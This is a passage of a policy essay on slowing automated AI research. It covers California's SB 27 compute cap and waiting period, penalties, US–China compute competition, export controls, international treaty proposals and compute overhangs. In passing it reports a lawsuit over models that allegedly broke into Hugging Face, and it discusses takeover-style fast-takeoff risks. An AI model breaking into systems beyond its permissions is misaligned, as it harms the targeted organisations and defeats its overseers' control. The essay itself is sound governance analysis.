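| Waiting period before a new frontier model may help with that research inside the company | 1 April 2027 | The length |
| State power to slow progress in other ways or set a minimum for safety | July 2027 | The limits, which officials would choose |
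| Independent verification of companies' reports | 1 October 2028 | – |

The California Office of Emergency Services would hold the powers that start in July. Before using them, it would have to make regulatory findings and consider less burdensome options, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*. These steps would protect companies from arbitrary orders, but each would also give them something to challenge in court.

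Companies would report monthly on how they divide their computing power. They would also describe their models' capabilities and survey employees about how much AI speeds up their work. METR had to get such information by agreement with Anthropic, and the law would make disclosing it routine.

Independent verification would start late, which is a serious weakness. For the first 18 months of the cap, nobody outside the company would have to check its figures, and the regulator would have no power to audit them. The AI Futures Project's 18-month example takeoff could start and finish before the first required check. One of Lifland's colleagues puts the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher as early as May 2027.

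AB 1, a companion bill from Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, could fill part of the gap. It would place state-assigned evaluators inside large developers, strengthen whistleblower protections and let the Office of Emergency Services suspend a model's training, use or release. The evaluators could also look at a developer's compute records if the bill's final wording gave them access.

### Where the bill stands

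The legislature has not yet considered SB 27. The legislative session starts in earnest on 4 January 2027 (White, 2026, *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*). An ordinary California bill that passed in 2027 would take effect in January 2028 at the earliest. For the limits to start in April, two-thirds of each chamber would have to pass the bill as an urgency measure, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra would have to sign it quickly.

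KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a package from the same day as SB 27 that includes a more restrictive measure, a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI. In *RTFB*, Mowshowitz (2026) supports SB 27, but would not have endorsed such a bill a year earlier because he feared the state would apply it badly or too aggressively. He reports that individual employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind support the bill, though one at OpenAI worries about capping a fraction of computing power.

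Congress could also override the bill. A bipartisan discussion draft, the *Great American AI Act*, would block state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, Newsweek reports. The block would last three years after the act passed. Nobody has formally introduced it. If Congress passed it as written in 2027, California probably couldn't enforce a research cap until 2030. Even without a federal law, developers could go to court over how far California may regulate computing in other states' data centres.

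### How definitions decide the bill's effect

Lifland and colleagues advised one of the bill's sponsors and want it to pass, but they warn that its current definitions could make it much less effective. Their main worry is that the bill exempts models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, so a company may use a new one for research immediately.

How much this weakens a waiting period depends on how fast algorithms improve. Suppose a company trained its last permitted large model with 10^26 FLOP, ten times the threshold. An exempt model would match it once algorithms had become ten times as efficient:

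| Pace of algorithmic progress | Time to become ten times as efficient |
|---|---|
| 3.5-fold a year, the estimate from the Llama and Qwen models | 22 months |
| Doubling every 3 months, Forethought's assumption for recent years | 10 months |
| Doubling every 11 days, Forethought's median just after full automation | 5 weeks |

At the two slower rates, a wait of a few months would still keep the company's best permitted researchers behind the frontier. At the fastest rate, a new exempt model would be as good as a large one only five weeks older, so extending the legal wait beyond five weeks would add little. The exemption would weaken the waiting period most late in a takeoff, when the wait is supposed to help most.

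Lifland and colleagues go further and think new exempt models can probably already beat the larger models allowed after a wait of several months. With software doubling every three months and a six-month wait, that would be true only if the older models had used less than about four times the threshold, or if small models have improved faster than these rates suggest. Either way, they are right to recommend removing or revising the exemption. The bill's limits already apply only to very large developers, so covering their smaller models would not burden universities or start-ups.

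The 10^25 FLOP threshold also affects which companies the bill covers, because only research spending on models above it counts towards the $1 billion. Anthropic now spends nearly $10 billion a quarter on computing power, so the bill would probably cover the leading developers today. If they moved more of their research to smaller models, they could fall below the $1 billion, unless the bill counted all AI research spending.

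SB 27 also has a loophole for research by outsiders. A start-up could work with a developer's newest model without waiting, and that work would not count towards the developer's cap. The bill does bar the developer from using a new model's output to "materially improve" frontier training methods or architectures. Courts might apply this ban to results the developer bought from others, but a clear rule on commissioned and purchased research would be safer.

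Even the unit of measurement can change whether a company complies. SB 27 counts operations, and each developer may choose how to measure them. If a company does research on half its chips, and those chips are a third as fast as the others, research takes 50% of its chip-hours but only 25% of its operations. Lifland and colleagues point out that companies with a wider mix of chips have more room to choose a favourable method, which is unfair to their competitors. If the state set one public conversion table, the same work would count equally at every company.

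Definitions can also discourage useful work. If safety tests counted towards a cap on research, a company near its limit would have a reason to run fewer. SB 27 avoids a similar problem by exempting testing and safety work from its waiting period.

### Whether the penalties would deter anyone

Only the attorney general could enforce SB 27. A court could order a company to stop breaking the law and fine it up to $1 million or a percentage of its global annual revenue, whichever is greater, for each violation and each day. The bill leaves that percentage blank too, and has no criminal penalties.

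The blank percentage matters a great deal. Anthropic's computing power cost it more than $100 million a day in the third quarter. A fine of $1 million a day would add less than 1% to that, and a company in a close race might pay it. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, a fine of 0.1% of revenue would be $50 million a day, which no management could treat as a normal cost.

A fine's deterrent effect also depends on the chance of getting caught. If a company thought that chance was one in ten, it would treat a $50 million fine like a $5 million one. Before October 2028, the attorney general would rely largely on whistleblowers and on mistakes in the companies' own reports to find violations. Starting independent verification earlier could therefore deter more violations than raising the fine. A court order to stop the research might hurt a company more than the fine, provided the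 court acted before the research produced results.

### What existing law allows

Without a new statute, the US government has much less power over AI research. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog objects that no existing statute mentions compute allocation, frontier training runs or capability caps, and that agencies have only the powers that statutes give them. The objection is sound but limited, because some older laws use broad terms.

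The Defense Production Act of 1950 comes closest. Under it, the president can require companies to put defence contracts first, and can allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. The president could plausibly use it to take computing power for government work, which would leave less for a developer's own research. Forbidding that research would be a much bigger step, because the act is meant to secure supplies and restricts the president's control over civilian markets to scarce materials essential for defence. These powers also lapse unless Congress renews them.

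The same act lets the government demand information from industry. In October 2023, President Biden used it to make developers report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, and President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. A president could try to use the act to require compute disclosures. That would give officials the figures they need but no power to change how companies use compute, and the next president could revoke the requirement in a day.

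Other federal powers cover narrower parts of the problem. Export controls can keep chips and model weights out of other countries, and can restrict foreign employees' access to technology in the United States, but they don't limit what a company's other staff do with its own model. The *International Emergency Economic Powers Act* applies only when a threat comes largely from abroad, and only to dealings with a foreign interest. The government could also write limits into its own contracts with developers, though a company could give up the contract if the limits cost it more than the work was worth.

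Any broad use of these laws would face a sceptical Supreme Court. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the court required clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides questions of vast economic and political significance. A national cap on AI research would very likely raise such a question. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the court ended judicial deference to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. A developer challenging the cap could ask a judge to suspend it during the case, and a one-year suspension would lose as much time as Larsen and Dean expect their 15% cap to gain.

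Existing law is more useful against companies that mislead the public. The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive business practices, and securities law punishes false statements to investors. States can also use general law after an incident, as Bonta has in California's suit against OpenAI for allegedly failing to secure and monitor the models that broke into Hugging Face. A court could order better safeguards in such a case, but only in response to the harm that led to the suit. It would have little reason to slow research that had not yet hurt anyone.

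California's current frontier AI law, SB 53, offers a way to start before SB 27 passes. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Larsen and Dean suggest that companies put their compute disclosures in this framework first. A company could also add a cap or a waiting period, and California could then fine it for breaking that commitment. But the company could later withdraw the commitment if it published the new framework and explained the change.

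## Whether restricted work moves abroad or resumes faster later

A law binds only the companies its government can reach, and only while it is in force. Even if every US developer obeyed a research cap, a fast takeoff could still happen in another country, or at the same companies after the cap ended.

A US developer would struggle to escape a cap by moving overseas, because it would need huge numbers of chips there and the US government controls their export. The bigger worry is that Chinese developers, which the cap would not cover, would carry on and take the lead.

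### How far ahead the United States is

The AI Futures Project puts the US lead over China in AI capability at four to eight months. Dan Wang's *America and China*, a November 2026 essay in Freedom Frequency, puts it at six to nine months. The best models that anyone can download are Chinese, and comparisons between these and closed models give a similar or smaller gap. Raschka estimated about three months, and in October Epoch AI found a gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity. Raschka compared only public models, and the leading US companies have stronger unreleased ones.

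The US lead in computing power is much larger. Parrack (2026), in the Forethought article *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that the United States has nine times as much AI computing power as China. Wang's figure is seven, and Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* gives ten. An earlier estimate in the AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* implies five.

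Parrack argues that this advantage would let a leading US company slow down without falling behind. Such a company has about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart. Research speed rises less than proportionally with computing power, so Parrack estimates that the US company's research is about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability, close to the square root of 3.5. The company could therefore match its Chinese rival's pace with less than a third of its research compute and use the rest for customers, safety and security.

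The US advantage in computing power also matters outside research. If China used half its AI computing power for research and the United States used the same absolute amount, the United States would have about 17 times as much left as China for running AI in its economy and armed forces.

Slowing research might also delay progress less than it seems to. Parrack points out that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. If a steadier pace avoided some of these setbacks, the company would make up part of the time it lost by slowing down.

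### How copying ties China's pace to America's

China is only four to eight months behind the US, but the AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if US development halted. Much of China's recent progress depends on American work, and a halt would leave it without new American work to draw on.

In distillation, a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a better one. This requires only access to the better model, so chip export controls do not prevent it. Spies can also steal a model's weights or the algorithms behind it, and researchers everywhere can use whatever US companies publish. If US companies slowed down, others would have fewer new models to distill and fewer new ideas to steal or read about. In *America First*, mtslive thinks slowing US capabilities would probably also slow progress on openly available models from other countries.

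How much China gains from copying is uncertain. The America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* notes that the best Chinese models have stayed a few months behind the best American ones since early 2025. The institute, an advocacy group, attributes this to the few months it takes to distill a new US model and release the result. The steady gap doesn't prove copying, because two developers working independently at the same speed would also stay the same distance apart. But without copying, something else would have to explain how a Chinese company with 3.5 times less computing power keeps up. Talent may be part of the explanation. Sharing may be too, since *Two Loops* (2026), a report by the USCC, a commission that advises Congress, finds that Chinese developers publish many details of their models.

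Copying helps a follower get close to the leader but does little to help it overtake. It also means that slowing the leader can shrink its lead in capability even if its lead in time stays the same. If Chinese companies always released copies of US models six months later, and a cap halved the pace of US progress, the US would still be six months ahead, but it would make only as much progress in those six months as it now makes in three.

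Some domestic rules could make copying easier. If a waiting period covered only internal use, a Chinese company could start distilling an American developer's new model before the developer's own researchers were allowed to use it. Extending the wait to outside use would prevent this, as would better detection of customers who collect outputs for training.

Theft would make any lead unreliable. The AI Futures Project says US companies are far from being secure against theft by governments, so if they raced to superhuman AI, China might get it almost immediately afterwards. A slowdown that gave the companies time to improve security could therefore leave the United States with a larger lead at the most dangerous level of capability, even if its lead were smaller at first.

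### How strict a US limit could be

Parrack's figures give a rough idea of how long the US lead would last under different caps. The table below assumes that the Chinese company starts six months behind, stops copying, and progresses at 53% of the US company's uncapped pace (1 divided by 1.9). The US company starts with 64% of its computing power in research, as in Larsen and Dean's example, and its pace changes with the square root of its research compute. Both companies' total computing power grows at the same rate.

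| US research share allowed | US pace compared with no cap | Time until the Chinese company catches up |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 56% | never |
| 15% | 48% | about 10 years |
| 10% | 40% | 3.6 years |
| 5% | 28% | 2 years |
| 0% | 0% | 11 months |

The last row matches the AI Futures Project's estimate of a year. The 15% row is much less certain than it looks, because the two companies' speeds are so close that a small error would change the result by years. But the table suggests that a moderate percentage cap would not quickly give China the lead, whereas a pause could do so within a year.

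A cap that froze the amount of research compute would be harder to sustain than one that froze research's percentage of total compute. If a US company had to keep its research compute at the amount it had on the first day of a 15% cap while both companies' total compute doubled every six months, the Chinese company would catch up in just under two years. So the limits that would slow a takeoff most are also the hardest for one country to keep.

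China could change these numbers by concentrating its chips. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that national totals matter less than whether China can give one company enough computing power to match the American frontier. With 3.5 times its current computing power, the leading Chinese company would match its American rival's supply. A US company under a 15% cap would then lose its six-month lead in about a year instead of ten.

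That would be possible only if the leading Chinese company now has less than about 29% of the country's AI chips. Other Chinese companies would also have to give up most of theirs. The United States could respond by relaxing the cap or pooling its own chips, and it would have far more of them. CSIS also expects China's position to weaken in the long run if frontier models need millions of chips each by 2030.

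In *The AI danger that matters most?* (2026), Marc Thiessen rejects a slowdown even for a country with a large lead. He quotes Chris Brose, president of the defence company Anduril, who warns that a country could lose a lead in self-improving AI and never regain it, because whichever country had the better AI would use it to improve faster.

This is possible, but Forethought's estimates suggest that a small lead in software matters less than a large lead in chips. A Chinese lead of two doublings in software efficiency would equal six months of progress at the rate Forethought assumes. With that lead, China's software would improve about 7% faster than America's at Forethought's median returns, and about 29% faster at returns of 2.5. America's 3.5-fold advantage in computing power makes research 90% faster, so the United States could probably catch up if it removed its cap in time. It could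 not catch up if the takeoff were over within weeks, or if China used its lead to attack American data centres.

### Whether export controls would hold

The argument for the US slowing down alone depends on keeping China's computing power small. US export controls restrict sales to China of the best AI chips and the machines that make them. According to CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, the best American chips are about five times as powerful as those of Huawei, China's leading designer, and will be seventeen times as powerful by 2027. In testimony to Congress, Feith put the present gap at five to eight times. Chinese companies can use more of the weaker chips, but the AI Futures Project estimated that the controls made computing power about 60% more expensive for them.

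Critics think the controls have encouraged China to become independent. Phenomenal World (2025) considers the restrictions at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as to have contained it. However, AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* argues that without the controls, the Chinese chipmaker SMIC would probably have become a much larger producer, behind only TSMC.

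Export controls may have made Chinese engineers more inventive while leaving them with fewer chips. For now, the shortage seems to matter more. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* finds that Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu and DeepSeek still rely mainly on Nvidia chips, and that restrictions on chipmaking equipment make large-scale production more expensive.

If the controls failed and the Chinese company doubled its computing power relative to its American rival, the ten years in the 15% row would shrink to less than two. *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (Pensalwar, 2026) calls on Congress to go beyond the chip controls it is preparing. To protect a slowdown, Congress would at least need to deal with distillation and theft.

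It is also unclear how hard China would race. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* finds that China is taking a different approach from the United States, although some Chinese companies also aim for human-level AI. Alibaba plans to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025. The Chinese government has its own reasons to fear AI it can't control, and the AI Futures Project thinks China might follow an American slowdown without a formal agreement. AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026) argues that the United States should seek Chinese restraint in return for its own.

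### What an international agreement would add

The AI Futures Project thinks a slowdown by the United States could gain at most a year or so unless China also slowed down. An international agreement could gain years and possibly decades. In a year, governments might improve security and try out new safeguards, but a decade would let them develop reliable ways to assess risk and correct early mistakes.

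The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes such an agreement in a scenario called Plan A, in which the United States and China act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing an interview about the plan, describe it as a verified deal to ban runaway intelligence explosions while AI keeps improving at a controlled pace. Change would still feel fast, because the economy roughly doubles every year and by the mid-2030s only 8% of Americans do paid work.

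Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the scenario's six authors, told Axios' *First look* that AI companies should be transparent about "everything but the model weights". If every developer had to publish its research, a company would gain little by rushing ahead in secret, outsiders could check its work, and other companies and countries would catch up with the leaders. Buteau explains in *AI 2040 is a governance plan, not a forecast* that the plan tries to ensure that no country can safely break the deal by turning a large data centre over to a sudden superintelligence project.

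The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of superintelligence, wants a stricter agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt dangerous advances until development can continue safely. People could keep using current AI applications. The coalition would limit the size of training runs, restrict research that leads towards superintelligence, and check compliance by tracking AI chips and how their owners use them.

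Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, a project for a MIRI fellowship, lists the limits:

| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10^22 FLOP | The developer must declare the run, get approval and accept oversight |
| Above 10^23 FLOP of post-training | Prohibited |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |

These limits are low. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, twenty times the highest permitted amount. The agreement would therefore stop the training of new frontier models, and would further weaken the software loop by restricting research into better algorithms.

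Either plan would need both countries to accept it. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that two countries can fear the same danger without having a bargain that both want to keep. They would still disagree about who stays ahead, who sets the thresholds and who may inspect data centres with military links. Friedman thinks Plan A avoids this problem by giving China much of what it would want. Kokotajlo's defence is that a good policy is worth recommending even to governments that will probably not listen.

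Access to chips might provide part of the missing incentive. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an international agency that would certify each country's regulation of frontier AI, somewhat as the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites. Countries without a certified system could not import advanced chips. Suppliers could enforce this rule more easily than nuclear controls because one to three companies dominate many steps in the chip supply chain, while each item on the international list of controlled nuclear goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

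Export controls could therefore give the United States more time if it slows down alone, and give it something to offer China in return for verified limits. The offer would be worth less if China learned to make enough good chips itself. Anthropic wants tighter controls partly because it thinks successful engagement with China on AI safety is most likely if the United States keeps its advantage in computing power. But China may see tighter controls as evidence that the United States wants to hold it back rather than make AI safe.

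Verification would be harder between countries than within one, because a government has more ways than a company to tamper with hardware and hide data centres. The AI Futures Project suggests modifying chips so that they can run models for customers but not train new ones. If governments reached a deal before this technology was ready, each country might have to switch off most of its AI chips for a time. Inspectors would also have to look for unmonitored chips outside the agreement, or "dark compute".

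### How small models could get around a training limit

Better algorithms would weaken these limits, as they would any fixed threshold. If efficiency kept growing 3.5-fold a year, a legal 10^24 FLOP run in five years would produce a model as capable as one trained with about 5 × 10^26 FLOP today, or 26 times what GPT-4 used. Even a 10^22 FLOP run, which a developer would not have to declare, would match a run of about 5 × 10^24 FLOP today, which is above the present ban's threshold. An older projection from CNAS, an American think tank, shows the cost of reaching a fixed capability falling about 1,000-fold in five years, including the effect of better chips.

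The planned restrictions on research would slow this, which makes them as important as the thresholds. The coalition could also lower the thresholds over time, but small runs are hard to find. If an H100 chip performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 1,000 of them can complete a run of 10^24 operations in a month, and ten can complete a run of 10^22 in the same time. Inspectors who had to stop even smaller runs would need to track almost every AI chip.

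Developers can also improve a small model's results by letting it reason for longer, which researchers call inference scaling. On GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, Ruiloba Portilla finds that a model trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens to match the score that a 10^25 FLOP model reached with 111,300, or about 14 times as many. If model size grows with the square root of training compute, the smaller model uses about a third as much computing power per token, so it needs around 4.5 times as much in total to match the larger one. A country with plenty of idle chips could supply the extra computing power.

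But longer thinking has limits. Ruiloba Portilla finds that scores level off after a certain number of tokens, and that models with more training still do better with the same number of tokens. Longer thinking is also a poor substitute for training on hard tasks. Of two open models from OpenAI, the larger was trained with nine times as much compute and gained about five times as much from each extra token on SciCode, a test of scientific programming. If AI research resembles that test, a legal model could not easily make up for its smaller training run by thinking longer.

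The other danger is that longer thinking could help train the next model. A developer could let a small model think at length about many problems, keep its best answers and train a successor of the same size to produce them quickly. The successor could then repeat the process from a higher starting point. Each training run might stay below the limits, because most of the computing would go into thinking rather than training.

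Ruiloba Portilla cannot tell from the data whether any company already runs this loop successfully, but its cost is falling fast. The cost of running models through one broad set of tests has been falling by a median factor of 73 a year. The limit of 10^23 FLOP on post-training would restrict how much a successor could learn from the answers, though better algorithms would weaken that limit too. A treaty could close more of the gap by also limiting the computing power a developer may use to generate training data.

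### Computing power that builds up during a pause

Even if every country obeyed a limit, progress could be faster after it ended because of an overhang. An overhang is unused computing power or ideas that could allow a sudden jump when the limit is lifted.

Suppose a company has 100,000 chips and uses 64,000 for research, and a government stops all its research for a year. The company can still buy chips to serve customers. If its chip count doubles every six months, it has 400,000 when the pause ends and can immediately put 256,000 of them into research. If the pace of research rises with the square root of the number of chips, the company then improves its models twice as fast as before the pause.

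A longer limit allows a larger jump when it ends. If the government instead froze research at 15,000 chips for two years, the company's total would grow to 1.6 million chips. On the day the freeze ended, it could raise its research compute 68-fold and its research speed about eightfold. This is a serious problem for the AI Futures Project's advice that the United States could speed up again if China got close to taking the lead, because suddenly removing a strict limit in the middle of a race could cause the fast takeoff that the limit was meant to prevent.

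Gan's model of an 18-month takeoff can be used to compare ways of imposing and lifting a limit. The table assumes a pause stops all research, and the last column includes any pause in the second half of the capability scale.

| Policy | Length of takeoff | Time in the second half |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 18 months | 2.9 months |
| One-year pause at the start, then no limit | 23.2 months | 2.1 months |
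| One-year pause at the start, then research compute grows at its old rate from its old amount | 30 months | 2.9 months |
| Research compute at 42% of normal throughout | 23.2 months | 3.4 months |
| No limit in the first half, then research compute at 10% of normal | 23 months | 7.9 months |
| One-year pause halfway, then no limit | 28.6 months | 13.5 months |

A pause at the start of the takeoff delays its end by only five months if the company may use all its new chips as soon as the pause ends, and it shortens the most dangerous period. Releasing the chips gradually keeps the full year's delay, but the company can then use only a quarter of its normal research share even after the pause officially ends. A limit late in the takeoff also delays the end by about five months, but it gives people almost four times as long with the most capable models as the early pause with a sudden release.

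The model leaves out ideas that accumulate while training is on hold, and these would make a sudden release worse. It also assumes that chip purchases continue at full speed. As felipecalerof notes, the overhang would grow more slowly if a research limit lasted long enough to weaken demand for chips.

felipecalerof prefers a limit that lets AI improve slowly throughout the dangerous stage. This uses up some of the overhang as it forms. A large overhang makes a limit harder to enforce, because breaking it brings a bigger reward and more companies and countries can afford to do so. It would also be possible to keep a slowly rising limit until algorithms or chips approached their natural limits, when removing it would no longer cause a jump.

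A long international agreement needs protection against a sudden collapse. Reassigning chips from research to serving customers does not provide it, because a company could switch them back within days. Chips that could not train models would be safer. For Plan A, the AI Futures Project proposes "mutually assured compute destruction" to stop stockpiled chips from causing a very fast takeoff if the deal broke down.

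### Whether to slow down now or later

If time is most valuable late in a takeoff, governments might do better to let AI advance quickly now and slow it down later. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* presents this as its best reconstruction of OpenAI's strategy. Safety researchers can learn more from systems close to the dangerous ones, and governments often respond only after they have seen what a technology does. There are also few frontier developers today, so they can coordinate more easily, and the chip overhang may be smaller now than it will be later.

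*An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* uses a simple model to support part of this argument. In the model, capability depends on investment, chip efficiency and software efficiency, and the takeoff starts when their combined effect reaches a fixed level. If a pause holds back software, companies reach that level later, with more money and better chips. More software improvements then remain to be found, and companies can run more AI researchers to find them. In one simulation, using up the available investment three times as fast before the takeoff more than doubles the takeoff's maximum speed.

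That result also undermines the case for racing ahead, because heavy early spending on chips makes takeoff faster in the model. The model is too rough to show how large either effect is. Its author spent 33 hours on it, chose several of the numbers arbitrarily and warns that it may be wrong in important ways. It also doesn't apply directly to a limit that stays in place during takeoff and keeps companies from using all the chips they have accumulated.

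In the earlier table, the early pause with a sudden release adds six months before the halfway point but removes 0.8 months after it, compared with no limit. The pause would be worthwhile only if a month late in the takeoff were worth less than about seven and a half months early on. One commenter on *Short timelines* values time during a takeoff ten times as much as time before it. At that ratio the pause would do harm, but a limit that continued through the second half would still help.

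Another commenter objects that companies cannot simply choose a slow takeoff, since its speed depends mostly on the technology. This is a strong argument against racing ahead without a firm plan to slow down later. If a company advanced quickly now in the hope of a slow takeoff and the takeoff turned out to be fast, it could not recover the time it had lost.

The AI Futures Project's forecasters would start aggressive limits by roughly the Automated Coder milestone. Their median estimates for its arrival range from 2027 to 2030. Some think starting aggressive limits today would clearly help, while others expect a neutral or slightly positive effect. All of them want to try moderate limits immediately so that officials and companies learn how to run stricter ones.

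A government that waits for the milestone before imposing a limit might change its mind, or take so long to agree that the milestone had arrived that companies passed more dangerous ones first. An early limit also sets a precedent. felipecalerof sees the same political advantage in a weak early version, but warns that once officials have the power to slow AI down, they may use it when another tool would work better.

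A weak percentage cap now and a stricter limit later would resolve much of this disagreement. By the estimates above, a 20% cap would hardly endanger the US lead. It would also leave a much smaller overhang than a pause. Governments could tighten the cap as AI took over more research, using measures such as how much AI speeds up researchers, how much computing power a company gives to internal AI agents, and how quickly scores on broad capability tests rise. felipecalerof suggests setting some of the changes in advance, so that a limit tightens automatically when a measure crosses a threshold.

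When to end the slowdown should also depend on evidence. If safety research at one level of capability stops producing useful results, it makes sense to let AI advance a little and then slow it again. Holding AI at one level too long also gives thieves more time to steal the best models and smaller developers more time to catch up. Even after the main dangers seem under control, a government should raise the limit in steps small enough that it can stop if the next models behave worse than expected.

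## Whether governments can react as fast as AI advances

If governments can respond to trouble as it appears, they don't have to plan every limit in advance. More capable AI causes more visible harm. Worried voters then push politicians to pass rules, which slow AI development. This balancing loop counteracts change, as a thermostat does, whereas the loops inside AI development amplify it. The balancing loop can restrain a takeoff only if it works fast enough.

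### How fast the response has to be

System dynamics, a method for simulating feedback, can make "fast enough" precise. Let C be AI capability, and L the amount of capability that rules and safeguards keep under control. The uncontrolled part, C − L, feeds further AI progress, but it also creates pressure for new rules:

growth of C = a × (C − L)

growth of L = k × (C − L)

The constant a measures how strongly capability speeds up its own growth, and k measures how quickly society adds restraint in response to the gap. Subtracting the second equation from the first shows that the gap grows at the rate a − k. If k is larger than a, the gap closes and capability levels off. If they are equal, capability grows in a straight line. If k is smaller, capability still grows exponentially, but more slowly than it would without new restraint.

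If k is only slightly larger than a, society still stops capability from growing, but only after it has grown a lot. If society starts with no restraint, capability levels off at k/(k − a) times its starting level. That is 2 times if k is double a, but 11 times if k is only 10% larger.

The response time, 1/k, is roughly how long society would need to close most of the gap if capability stood still. To stop the growth, it has to be shorter than about 1.4 times the doubling time:

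| Pace of AI progress | Longest response time that still stops growth |
|---|---|
| Doubling every 7 months, as METR's time horizon did until 2025 | 10 months |
| Doubling every 3.6 months, METR's figure for November 2026 | 5 months |
| Doubling every 11 days, Forethought's median for software just after full automation | 16 days |

The rows measure different things, so they illustrate the problem but don't predict when a law would succeed. A real law also takes effect all at once, and a very strict one could close a large gap on its first day.

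A fuller model splits k into steps. People have to notice the harm, worry about it and put pressure on politicians, and governments have to respond with a rule, first at home and then perhaps abroad. Each step takes time and loses some of the pressure. If four steps each passed on 80% of it, only 41% would reach the end. Some steps can also amplify the pressure, for example if an incident frightens people about what comes next, or if politicians act before voters ask them to. Modellers have to guess how much pressure each step passes on, so the model is better at showing where delay matters than at forecasting dates.

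Governments' response could weaken as AI developers earn more, because developers can spend more on lobbying and more of the economy depends on their products. In the equations, k would fall as C rises, so a response that was strong enough at first might later become too weak. Representative Thomas Massie, quoted in Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026), doubts that Congress will "ever bite the hand that feeds it", because technology executives fund politicians and help write the rules for their own industry.

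### Whether concern keeps up with capability

Barnett (2023), in *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk*, predicted that society's response would grow as AI improved, with rules becoming stricter and broader. Barnett thought that 2023 had already disproved the assumption, made in many stories of AI catastrophe, that society will hardly notice the danger. AI had barely affected the economy by then, yet President Biden had issued an executive order on it and Britain had held a safety summit. The essay gives a 60 to 90% chance that the United States will adopt sensible requirements for uncovering deception in the most powerful models before 2035.

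Concern has grown since then, but governments can also undo their responses, as President Trump did when he revoked Biden's order while AI kept improving. A rule that takes effect in 2034 wouldn't help against a takeoff that starts in 2027.

Barnett's forecast depends on AI improving noticeably over years, so that people can study each model's failures before a much stronger one appears. A fast takeoff would remove that condition, because most of the progress could happen inside a company within months, and the public might see little harm until late in the takeoff.

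The policy analyst Samuel Hammond, quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, pointed out in August 2026 that human delays used to create gaps between new models, which gave researchers and the public time to adapt. Hammond expected fully automated research to bring a leap like the one from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6 at least every 24 hours. This forecast is extreme, but legislatures could not keep up with even a much milder acceleration.

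*Homeostatic AI Progress* (Leicht, April 2025) gives reasons to expect more resistance when AI advances faster. Rapid growth strains a developer's organisation, customers compete with researchers for chips, and sudden change provokes more anger than gradual change. The sudden automation of weaving led to violent uprisings, while farming changed slowly enough for workers to move to cities and find other jobs.

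Leicht considered two ways around this resistance and thought both unlikely. AI might speed up its own development, or developers might stop releasing their best models, which would spare them much of the public reaction. Leicht expected investors to demand successful products before paying for more research. Both possibilities look more likely now, since METR has measured a speed-up at Anthropic, which is also holding back general release of new frontier models for now. A developer would have to keep its best models private only for the length of a takeoff, and could fund itself with revenue from older models in the meantime.

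### What made earlier restraint last

Public worry has slowed other technologies. *The AGI awakeness valley of doom* lists nuclear power, human gene editing, geoengineering and genetically modified crops in Europe among its examples.

US officials were able to act quickly after a nuclear reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979. Every reactor already needed a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, so the commission could stop granting new operating licences without waiting for Congress, and it did so for about a year. The much longer slowdown in the United States, during which France kept building reactors, also had economic causes. Utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors before the accident because construction costs were rising and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had expected, and they could burn coal or gas instead.

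Nobody is known to have cloned a person, even though the United States has no federal ban on human cloning. President Clinton barred federal funding for it within two weeks of the February 1997 announcement of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. The House of Representatives later voted twice for a ban, but the Senate passed neither bill. There are other reasons not to clone a person: the procedure would be dangerous for the child, there is little money in it, and most scientists oppose it.

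Like nuclear power, AI research needs large, visible buildings, which makes it easier to regulate. But it offers a larger reward for breaking the rules than cloning does, and a single violator matters more. When the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the first gene-edited babies in 2018, other scientists condemned him, a Chinese court sent him to prison, and the practice did not spread. A company that broke a limit on automated research might complete a takeoff before a court heard the case.

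In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, a review written before AI did much AI research, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) asked whether AI could make the world economy grow by more than 30% a year, and judged it "unlikely" that regulation would block this. Their argument centers on the reward for developing AI that could replace most workers. Such AI might raise output by several orders of magnitude and give its owner an overwhelming military advantage, so every government would be tempted to defect from an agreement to restrict it. Better algorithms and cheaper chips would also let more people train such systems, and enforcement would need more and more surveillance.

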